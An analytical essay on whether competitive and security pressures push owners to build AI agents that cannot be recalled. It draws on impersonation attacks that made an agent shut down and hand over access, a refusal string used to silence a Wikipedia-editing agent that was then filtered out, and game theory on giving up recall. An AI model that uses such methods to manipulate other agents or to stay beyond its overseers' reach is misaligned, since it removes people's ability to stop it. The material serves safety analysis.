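# Does competition push developers to build AI agents that cannot be recalled?

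## What does it mean to be able to recall an AI agent, and why might that be a weakness?

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built on a large language model, that plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser, a payment system or the controls of a drone. People who deploy one generally want a way to halt it when it malfunctions. Engineers call an agent interruptible if authorised people can pause, redirect or stop it at any point while it runs, and if it cannot tamper with the means they use. Fuller definitions also require that people can reverse what the agent has already done. Journalists and legislators prefer the term "kill switch" for any quick way of shutting an AI system down.

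The ability to recall an agent can become a weakness when its owner faces an opponent. The opponent may forge an order to stop, block a genuine one, or count on the owner to recall the agent under pressure. Developers, armed forces and customers might therefore push one another towards agents that nobody can recall. The strength of that push depends partly on how a stop order gets from a person to an agent and who else can interfere with it.

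### One stop order

In early 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to trick a small group of agents that ran around the clock in a live laboratory. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to an agent named Ash. It had its own virtual machine, an email account, permission to run commands, and text files that held its memory and standing instructions. Its owner, Chris, gave it orders over the chat service Discord.

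If Chris had sent a genuine order to shut down, Discord would have passed the message, along with Chris's display name and permanent user number, to OpenClaw, the open-source software that ran the agent. OpenClaw would have given the text and the instruction files to a language model, which would have written a shutdown command for OpenClaw to execute. The legal scholar Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a model's output does nothing until a program acts on it, so whoever controls the program can also stop the agent at that step.

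A recall channel is any path of this kind, whether it runs through a chat message, a radio link, a server command, a licence check or a physical button. An override is an order sent through the channel that takes precedence over whatever the agent was doing. Authentication is the check, usually cryptographic, that the order comes from someone with the authority to give it and is not an old order that an opponent has recorded and replayed.

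Ash's authentication was weak. A researcher with no authority over Ash took the display name "Chris" and asked for privileged actions. Ash refused in the channel where the two had already been in contact, because the researcher's user number had stayed the same. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier exchange and relied on the display name and the tone of the messages. There it complied with an order to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the impostor administrative access.

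This was a forged stop, an order from someone without authority that the agent obeyed as if it were genuine. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user number into the agent's instructions, but acknowledge that this fix is specific to Discord. Their study was exploratory, and several researchers failed at the same impersonation before one succeeded, so it can't be used to estimate how often such attacks work.

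In the same study, a researcher also persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" that the researcher could still edit, then added a "security test day" on which Ash was to make other agents shut down. Ash sent one of them a manipulative email. In these cases, the agent follows orders too readily. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a different problem, in which agents resist shutdown of their own accord.

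### What the agent does when it hears nothing

A forger needs a working channel, whereas a jammer blocks the channel so that genuine orders do not arrive. Whether the agent then carries on or stops depends on its default when it receives no orders.

Drone owners can already choose in a settings menu how a drone responds when it loses contact with its operator. Vehicles that run ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, check for a regular "heartbeat" signal from the operator's ground station. According to ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, owners can set a drone to do nothing, land at once or fly home if the signal disappears, and can also tell it to ignore the loss during a pre-programmed mission. For ground vehicles, the default threshold is five seconds without a heartbeat, according to ArduPilot's *rover failsafes*, and owners have the same option to let the mission continue.

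Jamming a drone's link to its owner helps an opponent however the drone responds. If the drone carries on, its owner cannot recall it while the jamming lasts. If it lands or turns for home, the jammer has ended the mission without forging an order, so better authentication does not help.

The same trade-off would arise in a data centre. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) reports a suggestion by Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, that every AI chip could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop working without it. Such a chip would halt a runaway system even if no order could reach it, but anyone who held up the messages for long enough could also halt a well-behaved one.

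### Where a stop can act

Chris could also have stopped Ash, at least in part, by closing its accounts or switching off its virtual machine instead of sending it a message. Perez distinguishes six places where someone can halt a running agent, and finds that none of them stops it completely on its own.

| Where the stop acts | Who usually controls it | What the stop leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already on their way may still take effect |
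| Accounts and connections to tools | The organisation that deploys the agent | The program may retry or find another route |
| The server that runs the agent's program | Deploying organisation or cloud company | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The agent's program keeps running, with requests to its tools already sent |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls govern who acquires chips, not how they operate |
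| Electrical power | Utility or data centre | Messages, payments and changed records remain, and logs may be lost |

Stops also differ in breadth. A hardware-level stop may disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, and broader stops do more collateral damage, according to *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The briefing calls whoever has technical control of a stop its "intervention owner", who need not be the technology's developer or owner.

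The items on this list make it hard to lock an agent, meaning to make it impossible for its owner to recall. Deleting the stop command from the agent's software achieves little while a cloud company can still switch off the server. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cut-off is technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He thought that doing the same on a global scale would be almost impossible. A lock is therefore most plausible for agents that have left their owner's physical reach, such as a drone in flight or a program with copies on many machines in unknown places. It is less plausible for an ordinary office agent on a rented server, which several people could shut down.

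### Why an owner might remove the channel

One motive for building an agent without a recall channel is security, because an opponent can forge a recall order or jam the channel. David Danks, a philosopher who then headed a department at Carnegie Mellon University, described the problem in *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, an interview in the security issue of the software magazine Increment (*Issue 7*, November 2018). If you give a system an off button, he said, "the adversary is going to try very hard to push the button themselves".

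Danks proposed keeping people in control by moving their decision earlier. A person would examine the weapon and its surroundings and approve or reject the mission before it starts, knowing that recall may be impossible afterwards. This suits a weapon that flies for two minutes better than one that circles for a day, because the longer an agent runs, the more the person approving its launch has to foresee. Danks mentioned loitering weapons, which can wait over an area for long periods without human oversight, as a case with "all kinds of implications".

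Escalator stop buttons have a version of the security problem. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority at first avoided drawing attention to them, for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them. Hiding a stop button from people who would misuse it also hides it from people who need it. If an owner removes an AI agent's recall channel altogether, no one can recall the agent, even when they need to.

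The other motive for giving up recall is bargaining, which applies even if the opponent never interferes with the recall channel. Suppose two navies each send a robotic vessel into the same narrow strait. If one navy knows that the other can call its vessel back, it can hold course, make threats and wait for the recall. But a navy that cannot recall its vessel cannot give way, and a rival that understands this has more reason to turn aside. This is the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to yield and both lose most if neither does.

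Game theorists call such a step a commitment, meaning an action that removes or penalises some of one's own later options in order to change what others do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) includes destroying one's own options among the commitments that an agent can make alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies the idea to reassurance, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not attack them after gaining a decisive lead in AI. It considers "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make such an attack difficult or impossible. An owner who removes recall also gives up an option in order to influence others, though the option is to retreat rather than to attack. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) offers a precedent in the Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders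 could no longer order one. Its threat of retaliation was credible partly because there would have been little chance to override the system once it was triggered.

### Why the motive matters

The security reason for removing the recall channel holds even if nobody knows the channel is gone, because a forged order cannot work on an agent that has no way of receiving orders. The bargaining reason holds only if the opponent believes the channel is gone. *Demonstrating Restraint* defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe its maker will uphold. An opponent who has not heard that the channel is gone, or does not believe it, will press for a recall as before.

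An owner who secretly removes the ability to recall an agent gets the full security benefit but no bargaining benefit. The owner is worse off in a confrontation, because the opponent keeps pushing for a concession the owner can no longer make, and neither side yields. An owner who falsely claims to have removed recall may deter the opponent for as long as the bluff lasts, but an attacker can still find the recall channel.

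The two motives also call for different remedies. Signed stop orders may deal with much of the forgery risk while leaving the owner in charge. They don't help with the bargaining problem, because the owner can still give in to an opponent and stop the agent. An opponent who knows how reliable the stop orders are may even press harder.

Whether owners publicize that an agent cannot be recalled is a rough clue to why they gave up recall. An owner who wants bargaining power has to publicize it and find some way to prove it, while one who worries only about hackers and jammers has no need to tell anyone. If an armed force quietly builds a drone that continues its mission after losing its radio link, security is the likelier reason.

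### Removing a switch and moving it

An agent may still be stoppable after its owner removes someone else's power to stop it. If a company runs its agent on a model rented from a developer, the developer can cut the service at any time. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it withdrew two models from all customers to comply with a US government order. If the company switches to a model that it runs on its own machines, the developer can no longer stop the agent, but the company still can. A law can also transfer the power to recall an agent, or extend it to someone else. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to shut systems down.

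The public may be better or worse off when an agent's off switch passes to a new holder. But a customer that rejects an agent because someone else can switch it off remotely has shown only that it doesn't want others to have that control. Its choice would be evidence of demand for agents that nobody can recall only if it gave up its own switch as well.

Handing the switch to someone else can serve both motives without a lock. The new holder may guard the channel better and may also be harder to pressure. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* lists delegating decisions to a trusted third party as one commitment device. For this to work, the opponent has to believe that the third party will not yield and that the owner cannot take the switch back.

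The lack of a switch also doesn't prove that competition removed one. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, no stop took place, and where a stop had been possible but absent, physical and agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity for it. These figures don't distinguish switches that owners removed from switches that nobody built, which can happen without competition. Other owners may have a working switch but not use it. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned" to use one, because a shutdown hurts an owner's competitive position and operations. That reluctance can do as much damage as being unable to stop the system, but a reluctant owner can still decide to stop it.

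## How have opponents turned stop signals against their owners, and what did the owners do next?

Designers usually make an emergency stop easy to trigger. Perez notes that under the international standard for machinery, a single human action must be enough to start one, and the stop must override every other function. For simple machines such as escalators, the law deters misuse by punishing it afterwards. The damage is also limited because a prankster has to stand next to the escalator's button, whereas a stop order sent by radio or over the internet doesn't require the sender to be nearby.

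Perez describes six scenarios in which a stop fails, but none in which an opponent causes the stop. An opponent can exploit a stop in at least six ways.

| Method | What the opponent needs |
|---|---|
| Forging an order | Equipment that can send on the channel, and a receiver that does not check who is sending |
| Replaying an old order | A recording of a genuine order, and a receiver that does not check whether the order is new |
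| Creating the conditions for an automatic stop | Knowledge of what makes the system stop, and a way to put it in the system's path |
| Jamming | A way to drown out or cut the channel |
| Stealing the key | Access to the secret, account or server that makes an order valid |
| Coercing the key holder | Legal, physical or financial power over someone who can send a genuine order |

Authentication protects against forged and replayed orders, but not against an opponent who blocks the channel, holds the real key, controls the person who holds it, or stages the conditions under which the system is designed to stop.

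### Polish trains

Trains in Poland carry an analogue radio that applies the emergency brake when it receives a signal called radio-stop. Railway staff use the signal to prevent collisions. The signal never changes and does not identify its sender, so there is little difference between forging it and replaying a recording of it.

On the night of 25 August 2023, someone sent the signal near Szczecin and halted more than 20 trains. Traffic resumed about two and a half hours later, according to *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*, a report by the Ukrainian transport portal CFTS. Officials cited in Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) said nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed that weekend, and a forger seemed to need only a simple walkie-talkie. The following Tuesday, false signals stopped another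 25 trains in four regions, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023).

Police arrested two men, one of them a police officer, and accused them of sending the signal three times on the Sunday morning. Railway staff had reportedly heard the Russian national anthem over their radios, but a leading cybersecurity website said a prank was the most likely explanation, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023).

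The railway first changed its procedures. Ireneusz Merchel, then head of the state company that runs the tracks, said in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that dispatchers now contacted drivers at once to ask whether a stop was genuine. If it was not, the trains moved on within minutes. This shortens the delay from each false alarm, but staff also learn to doubt alarms that may be real. Merchel maintained that the false stops endangered nobody, because the signal exists to prevent danger.

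Changing the equipment took much longer. The Polish Ministry of Infrastructure (2025) told parliament that in November 2023 it had ordered the track company to solve the problem and report every month. It had also asked the defence minister for help in detecting forgers. The company had begun to replace 500 old radio sets with ones that could handle a stop signal that is harder to imitate, but it planned to start studying such a signal only in 2025, and train companies would have to accept the change. The ministry said that the analogue signal could disappear entirely only once GSM-R, an encoded digital radio system, was running. It could give no date for that because the track company and its contractor were in mediation over the schedule.

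People kept forging the signal in the meantime. In April 2025 Poland's internal security agency (ABW) announced the arrest of a 57-year-old man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year. In *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* (2025), the agency accused the man of risking a large-scale transport disaster, a more serious view than Merchel had taken.

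The digital system went live on its first lines, around Warsaw and Gdańsk, in December 2025. Eleven more sections followed in February 2026, bringing coverage to about 1,500 of the roughly 13,800 kilometres in the plan the ministry described. The track company expects the system to cut the risk of false alarms sharply, according to PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026). Two and a half years after the attacks, most of the planned network still lacked the secure channel, but the railway never proposed running trains without a stop signal.

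Digital radio has a different weakness, which is that trains stop by default when they lose the signal. *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (Rzeczpospolita, 2026) reports that trains across Germany stood still for about two hours on 23 June 2026 after the railway's digital communications system broke down. This was a fault, not an attack, but a jammer could exploit the same default.

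### Brake radio on North American trains

American freight trains carry a device on the last car that reports its status to the locomotive by radio and applies the rear brakes on command. The radio messages include a checksum, a number used to detect whether interference has garbled them, but nothing that proves who sent them. This flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-1727, could let a forger stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail, according to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency.

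The industry had known about the flaw since 2005, when, according to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, it was first reported to the Association of American Railroads. Neil Smith, a security researcher, found it independently in 2012 and spent years trying to have it fixed. According to Smith, the association wanted real-world proof, not just laboratory results, and that was hard to provide without endangering a train. Another researcher, Eric Reuter, presented the problem at a hacking conference in 2018. Smith submitted it again in 2024, and CISA published its advisory the following July.

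Smith and Chris Butera of CISA disagree about how dangerous the flaw is. Smith said that someone with equipment costing less than $500 could control a train's brakes from very far away, and could even shut down the national railway system. Butera replied that widespread attacks are unlikely because an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, deep knowledge of the protocol and specialised equipment. Both could be partly right, since stopping one train is far easier than stopping a whole network. CISA had received no report of anyone exploiting the flaw, so the flaw's known cost so far is the price of the replacement.

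That replacement covers roughly 25,000 devices in locomotives and 45,000 at the rear of trains, and the industry expected to start in 2026. Manufacturers cannot fix the old equipment individually, because the weakness lies in the protocol they all share. Siemens told its customers that it planned no software fix and could offer no countermeasure for its own products. The Polish railway faced a similar obstacle, since a new stop signal is useless until every train can recognise it. An owner with a private fleet of AI agents could change its stop orders much faster than either railway.

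### Traffic cones and robotaxis

Engineers design driverless cars to stop when they cannot tell whether it is safe to go on. In the summer of 2023, Safe Street Rebel, a group of anonymous activists in San Francisco, found that they could trigger this stop by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet, without sending the car any command. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reported that the group published a video of the method in July. The group was protesting against a plan to let Waymo and Cruise carry paying passengers at all hours.

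Activists had disabled dozens of driverless cars with traffic cones by September, and each car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone, according to Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023). Waymo had about 100 cars on the road at a time and Cruise had up to 300 at night, so the campaign was more of a nuisance than a blockade. Neither company answered questions about why the cones worked, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*.

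Waymo called the practice vandalism and said it would call the police. It took similar measures when protesters in Los Angeles attacked its cars in 2025. The company temporarily changed where its cars operated, and it has helped police find suspects, according to NBC News' *Why Waymo cars became sitting ducks during the L.A. protests*. Neither company announced that it had programmed its cars to keep driving with something on the bonnet. They had good reason not to program them that way, since a car that keeps driving with a cone on its bonnet might also do so with a person there.

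### A phrase that silenced AI agents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to publish a string of characters that made Claude refuse to continue. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explained that developers could include the string in a prompt to test how their software handled a refusal. But Claude stopped whenever the string appeared in its input, including on a web page that an agent had fetched.

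In March 2026 an agent built on Claude began writing Wikipedia articles under the name TomWikiAssist. Wikipedia forbids articles written by AI, and an editor posted the string on the agent's talk page. The agent fell silent. When another editor tried the string about a week later, it no longer worked because the operator had changed the agent's code, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*.

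*The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a post on the agent's own blog, describes the repair. Each time the agent's scheduled program fetched the talk page, its session ended without an error message. The logs recorded violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent had done something wrong, so the first attempted fix was to take away its Wikipedia task. That did not help, because the string was already in the stored history that the agent reread on each run. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The operator then cleared the history and added a filter that replaces the string before Claude can read it. The agent submitted a similar filter, on by default, to the open-source project whose software it ran on. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that the agent also used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents,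 to describe ways around the string.

*Blocking Claude* reports putting the string in web pages to keep the model away. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, warns that a document could carry the string to stop an AI auditor from examining it, and that the aborted audit might look like a completed one. Frichette, in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, points to malware that used the technique and records that Anthropic had disabled the string's effect by May 2026.

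So the operator removed this stop within days and the developer removed it within months, far faster than either railway acted. But the comparison favors neither side of the argument. The string was a testing aid that anyone could use, and the operator lost nothing by filtering it out, since he could still stop the agent himself. The Wikipedia editors, who had a fair reason to want the agent stopped, lost a way to stop it. They had already blocked its account, and after the string failed they also blocked it from editing its own talk page.

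### A key holder under orders

An opponent can trigger a stop signal without forging it by putting enough pressure on the key holder. A possible example is the US government order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Perez reports that the government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards, while Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known and that nobody had shown any harm. After training a filter against the method, the company restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

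Whether this counts as an attack depends on whether the order was justified, and the government has published neither the order nor its legal basis. Either way, Anthropic could not refuse the order, and the stop that followed was genuine, so no check on the sender would have blocked the stop. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

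### Malware

If attacks on stop signals drive owners to remove them, the effect should be strongest in malware, because police, security companies and victims all want to stop it, and its developers have no regulator to satisfy and no concern for bystanders. Yet the outcomes differed across three well-known programs.

WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, spread to more than 200,000 computers in May 2017. Before doing any damage, it tried to contact an unregistered web address and quit if the address answered. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address for about $10 on the first day, without knowing that this would stop the program, and halted most of the outbreak. He suspected that WannaCry's creators had meant the check to detect researchers' test machines, on which any address may seem to answer.

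WannaCry carried on if its check of the address got no response, so the defenders had to keep the address online. Unknown attackers tried, in effect, to jam this stop signal by flooding the address with traffic. Knocking it offline would have revived dormant infections. Within days, altered versions of WannaCry appeared, some with a different address and at least one with no working check. In 2019, the security company Sophos examined more than 2,700 variants, which made up nearly all of its recent WannaCry detections, and found that every one bypassed the check.

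Copies that ignored the address kept spreading while the others went quiet, and nobody had to weigh control against security for that to happen. Sophos also found that the file-encrypting code was broken in all of those variants. This probably helped them survive, because the owners of infected computers had little reason to notice them.

The creators of Conficker, a worm that infected millions of computers from late 2008, instead secured the channel they used to send it orders. Infected machines looked for new instructions at a list of web addresses that changed every day. Defenders worked out the list in advance and registered the addresses, but they could not send orders because the worm accepted only files carrying its creators' cryptographic signature. In response to the registrations, the creators lengthened the daily list from 250 addresses to 50,000 and added a way for infected machines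 to pass updates to one another. They also corrected a flaw in their signature software after the software's designers announced it. They needed the channel because the infected computers were of no use to them without a way to send orders.

PlugX, a spying tool that the US government links to hackers working for China, had a much weaker channel. One version took orders from whoever controlled a particular server address, and those orders could include a command to delete itself. The French security company Sekoia obtained the abandoned address in 2023 for $7. French authorities began using the self-delete command on infected machines in 2024, and in January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had used it, with court approval, to remove PlugX from about 4,200 US computers. The hackers seem to have done nothing to prevent this, apparently because they had lost interest in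 those machines and so had no reason to protect the command.

### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers. It can hold large sums of money, and once it is running, nobody can change or stop it unless its developers built in a way to do so. It is about the closest thing in commercial use to an agent that its owner has locked.

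Some smart contracts include a way to shut them down, and it can fail badly. In 2017, several hundred digital wallets made by the company Parity relied on one shared contract, which included a command to destroy itself. A flaw in the setup let a user make himself the contract's owner and give the command. He said this was an accident. The wallets stopped working with about 514,000 units of the currency ether inside, then worth some $150 million. Parity proposed a change to the Ethereum blockchain to release the money, but Ethereum's community did not adopt it. In 2024, Ethereum's developers made the self-destruct command almost powerless for every contract, mainly to simplify how the blockchain stores data and only partly because of attacks.

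Going without a stop is also risky. Balancer, an exchange built from smart contracts, gave its team an emergency pause for each pool of money but let that power expire after a fixed period, so that customers would not have to trust the key holders forever. A thief who steals a pause key can freeze everyone's money, and a key that can also rewrite the contract may let the thief take it. In November 2025 attackers exploited an arithmetic error and drained more than $100 million. Balancer's team paused the pools it still could, but it had no way to pause the many pools that were past the deadline.

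### What the owners did

The order to Anthropic is too contested to count as an attack, which leaves eight cases in which someone exploited a stop signal or could have.

| Case | Response | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's test string | Removed | The operator filtered it out within days, and Anthropic disabled it within months |
| WannaCry | Removed | Altered copies without a working check outlived the original |
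| Parity's wallets | Removed | Ethereum disabled the command seven years later, mostly for other reasons |
| Conficker | Secured | Signed orders from the start, then more routes for them |
| Polish trains | Partly secured | Digital radio on about 1,500 km, the analogue signal elsewhere |
| North American trains | Left alone for some 20 years | Replacement due to start in 2026 |
| Robotaxis | Left alone | The companies relied on police and changes of route |
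| PlugX | Left alone | The hackers had abandoned the server |

What owners stood to lose predicts their response better than the severity of the attack does. Forged signals stopped scores of trains in Poland and the railway kept its stop signal, while an operator filtered out Claude's test string after one comment on a talk page. The stops that disappeared were of little or no use to the people who removed them. Without an emergency stop, however, a railway risks collisions, and Conficker's creators would have lost control of their own network without their channel. On this evidence, owners who depend on a recall channel tend to repair it or tolerate the attacks.

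Eight hand-picked cases can show that a response is possible and refute the claim that owners always remove a stop once someone exploits it, but not how often owners remove one. The sample also over-represents stops that still exist, because a forged signal makes the news, while a company that quietly deletes a switch or never builds one usually does not.

The more serious gap is that none of the eight cases has an owner who badly wants to avoid accidents and also faces an enemy who attacks the channel every day, as an army flying drones under jamming does. The railways and taxi companies faced pranksters and protesters, and their regulators were unlikely to let them abandon an emergency stop. Malware writers faced determined, well-funded opponents but did not care whom their programs harmed.

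## When does giving up the power to recall strengthen a bargaining position?

One reason to remove the recall channel is that it can be attacked, and the other is that removing it can strengthen a bargaining position. Economists and strategists worked out the bargaining theory in the 1950s and 1960s, with wage disputes and nuclear war in mind.

### The power to bind oneself

A buyer and a seller often have a range of prices at which both would rather trade than walk away. Whatever price one insists on, the other knows that the first would have settled for a worse one. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) argued that the advantage therefore goes to whoever can give up the ability to concede, since "freedom may be freedom to capitulate".

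Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. Refusing to pay more is unlikely to work if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. But he could make an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he won't do it. A seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

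Schelling then considers two people who bargain by letter, where an offer binds its writer as soon as he signs it. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, leaving both bound to incompatible offers. If the post cannot reach one of them, and the other knows this, the unreachable one has the advantage. He cannot learn of his rival's commitment and hold back his own, so the rival has to hold back instead. Being out of reach also makes threats less effective, because a kidnapper cannot collect a ransom from relatives he cannot contact. But the relatives must be out of reach before the kidnapper commits himself, because being out of town when his messenger arrives is too late.

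The owner of an AI agent with no recall channel can still receive threats, but cannot comply with a demand to recall it. Schelling described the same protection in trucks with signs that read "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control" and in banks with time locks on their vaults. A robber gains nothing by threatening a driver or bank employee who cannot open the lock, and an opponent would likewise gain nothing by threatening the agent's owner.

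In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling describes two countries that tried to give up the power to recall their own soldiers. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it. They were to treat any order to stop as false, and to keep resisting even if the enemy threatened to bomb. A Swiss order of April 1940 told every soldier that any instruction not to fight was enemy propaganda. Such rules guard against forged orders to stop, and they may also discourage an invader who hopes to end the fighting by frightening the government. Schelling thought their main purposes were discipline and morale, and he warned they could be "quite dangerous". A government with a good reason to stop might have struggled to get anyone to obey.

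The best-known image of giving up control to gain leverage comes from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. His *On Escalation* (1965) compares an international crisis to the teenage game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other until one swerves. In Kahn's version, one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window, so the other has to swerve. An essay in the New Statesman mentions a milder trick, pretending to be drunk. Kahn saw that throwing away the wheel fails if the other driver isn't looking or has thrown out his own.

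### An island with two bridges

Jean Tirole gives a simple version of the argument in his textbook *The Theory of Industrial Organization* (1988). Two armies want an island between their countries, connected to each by a bridge. Each would rather let the other have the island than fight over it. One army occupies the island and burns the bridge back to its own country. The other army then stays away, because troops who cannot go home would have to fight if attacked.

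Collins, in *Game theory exercises*, assigns payoffs to a similar story. Atlantis has troops on the island, and El Dorado must decide whether to attack. El Dorado gets 2 if it concedes the island and 3 if it attacks and Atlantis retreats. If attacked, Atlantis gets 2 if it retreats and 1 if it fights. To complete the example, suppose a battle is worth 0 to El Dorado and holding the island in peace is worth 4 to Atlantis.

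| What happens | El Dorado | Atlantis |
|---|---|---|
| El Dorado concedes | 2 | 4 |
| El Dorado attacks, Atlantis retreats | 3 | 2 |
| El Dorado attacks, Atlantis fights | 0 | 1 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, working back from the last decision. While the bridge stands, Atlantis decides last, and it would retreat for a payoff of 2 rather than fight for 1. El Dorado can foresee this, so it attacks, which gives it 3 instead of the 2 it would get by conceding. Atlantis retreats and gets 2.

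Without the bridge, Atlantis has no last decision to make, because an attack leads straight to a battle. El Dorado now compares 0 for attacking with 2 for conceding, and concedes. Atlantis gets 4, twice what it got before, although it has gained no soldiers and has lost its only way home. Losing the bridge does not hurt Atlantis, because the battle never takes place.

### Two vessels in a strait

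In the island game, only one side can burn a bridge, but in the strait with the two robotic vessels, either navy can lock its own vessel. Suppose the navies, North and South, have the following payoffs, with North's listed first.

| | South keeps recall | South locks |
|---|---|---|
| **North keeps recall** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **North locks** | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

If both owners keep the power to recall their vessels, they agree to share the strait and each gets 3. If only one gives up that power, the other recalls its vessel and gets 1, while the vessel that can't be recalled passes and earns its owner 5. If both give it up, the vessels collide.

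Suppose North decides first and South sees its choice. If North locks, South gets 1 by yielding and −10 by locking, so it yields and North gets 5. If North keeps recall, South gets 5 by locking and 3 by keeping recall, so it locks and North gets 1. North therefore does better by locking. North would gain from locking even if South could not lock, because it would get 5 instead of 3.

Locking risks a large loss for a small gain. Against a rival that would otherwise keep recall, North gives up a certain 3 for either 5 or −10. Locking raises North's expected payoff only if the chance of a collision is below about 13%. If a collision left each side with −100 instead of −10, the chance would have to be below about 2%. The case for locking therefore depends on how sure North can be that South will give way.

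South will give way only if North cannot undo the lock, South sees the lock and believes in it, South has not locked first, and South can still turn its own vessel. A burnt bridge meets the first two conditions almost by itself, because everyone can see the smoke and nobody can rebuild a bridge quickly, but software meets them much less easily.

### Whether the owner can undo it

Tirole shows how the ability to reverse a commitment affects its value, using two firms that decide how much capacity to build. The more they build in total, the less each unit earns. If capacity is measured so that a total of 1 would leave no profit, two firms that choose at the same time build 1/3 each and earn 1/9 each. If one firm can build first and cannot sell its plant afterwards, it builds 1/2, the other builds only 1/4, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/8.

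Once the rival has settled on 1/4, however, the first firm would earn more with 3/8 than with 1/2. If it could easily sell the surplus machines, it would. A rival that expected this would build more than 1/4 from the start, and the first firm would lose the advantage of moving early. Tirole concludes that machines with a good second-hand market make poor commitments.

Software resembles those machines. An owner who deletes a stop command can restore it from a backup or send it out in the next update. The commitment therefore still depends on the owner's resolve, which the opponent already doubted.

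An owner could hand the remaining switches to someone else, but an opponent could then bargain with that person. Schelling saw this problem in his house example, where the seller can offer the third person a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. Most contracts of this kind, he wrote, merely "shift the locus and personnel of the negotiation". If an agent runs on a rented server, an opponent who gets nowhere with the owner can turn to the cloud company. Schelling suggested making bets with many people, so that buying them all out becomes too expensive. A program with copies on many machines under separate owners would have similar protection, but it would be almost impossible to stop when it goes wrong.

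Sending an agent out of reach is a firmer commitment than deleting the code used to recall it. One of Schelling's examples is a messenger who carries an offer so far from his employer that no new instruction could reach him before time runs out. The employer hasn't destroyed anything, and can give the messenger new orders when he returns. A submarine drone on a two-day mission in deep water is out of reach in much the same way.

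### Whether the opponent can see it

Schelling called a commitment that the other side cannot observe "a needless surrender of flexibility". He assumed that the other side could at least sometimes see a commitment clearly. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even a little noise in what the other side observes eliminates the first mover's advantage.

Tirole's two firms show why. Suppose the rival is certain that the first firm will build 1/2, and learns the actual size from reports that are occasionally wrong. If a report gives 3/8, the rival assumes the report is wrong and still builds 1/4. The first firm can therefore safely build 3/8. The rival can work this out, so it has no reason to expect 1/2. The only expectation consistent with this reasoning is that each firm builds 1/3, as if neither had moved first.

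Noise has a different effect in the strait, where it leaves North unsure that locking first will make South yield. The outcome in which North locks and South yields is still stable, because neither navy would gain by changing its choice alone, but so is the outcome in which South locks and North yields. South may therefore expect to win and dismiss any sign of North's lock as a false reading.

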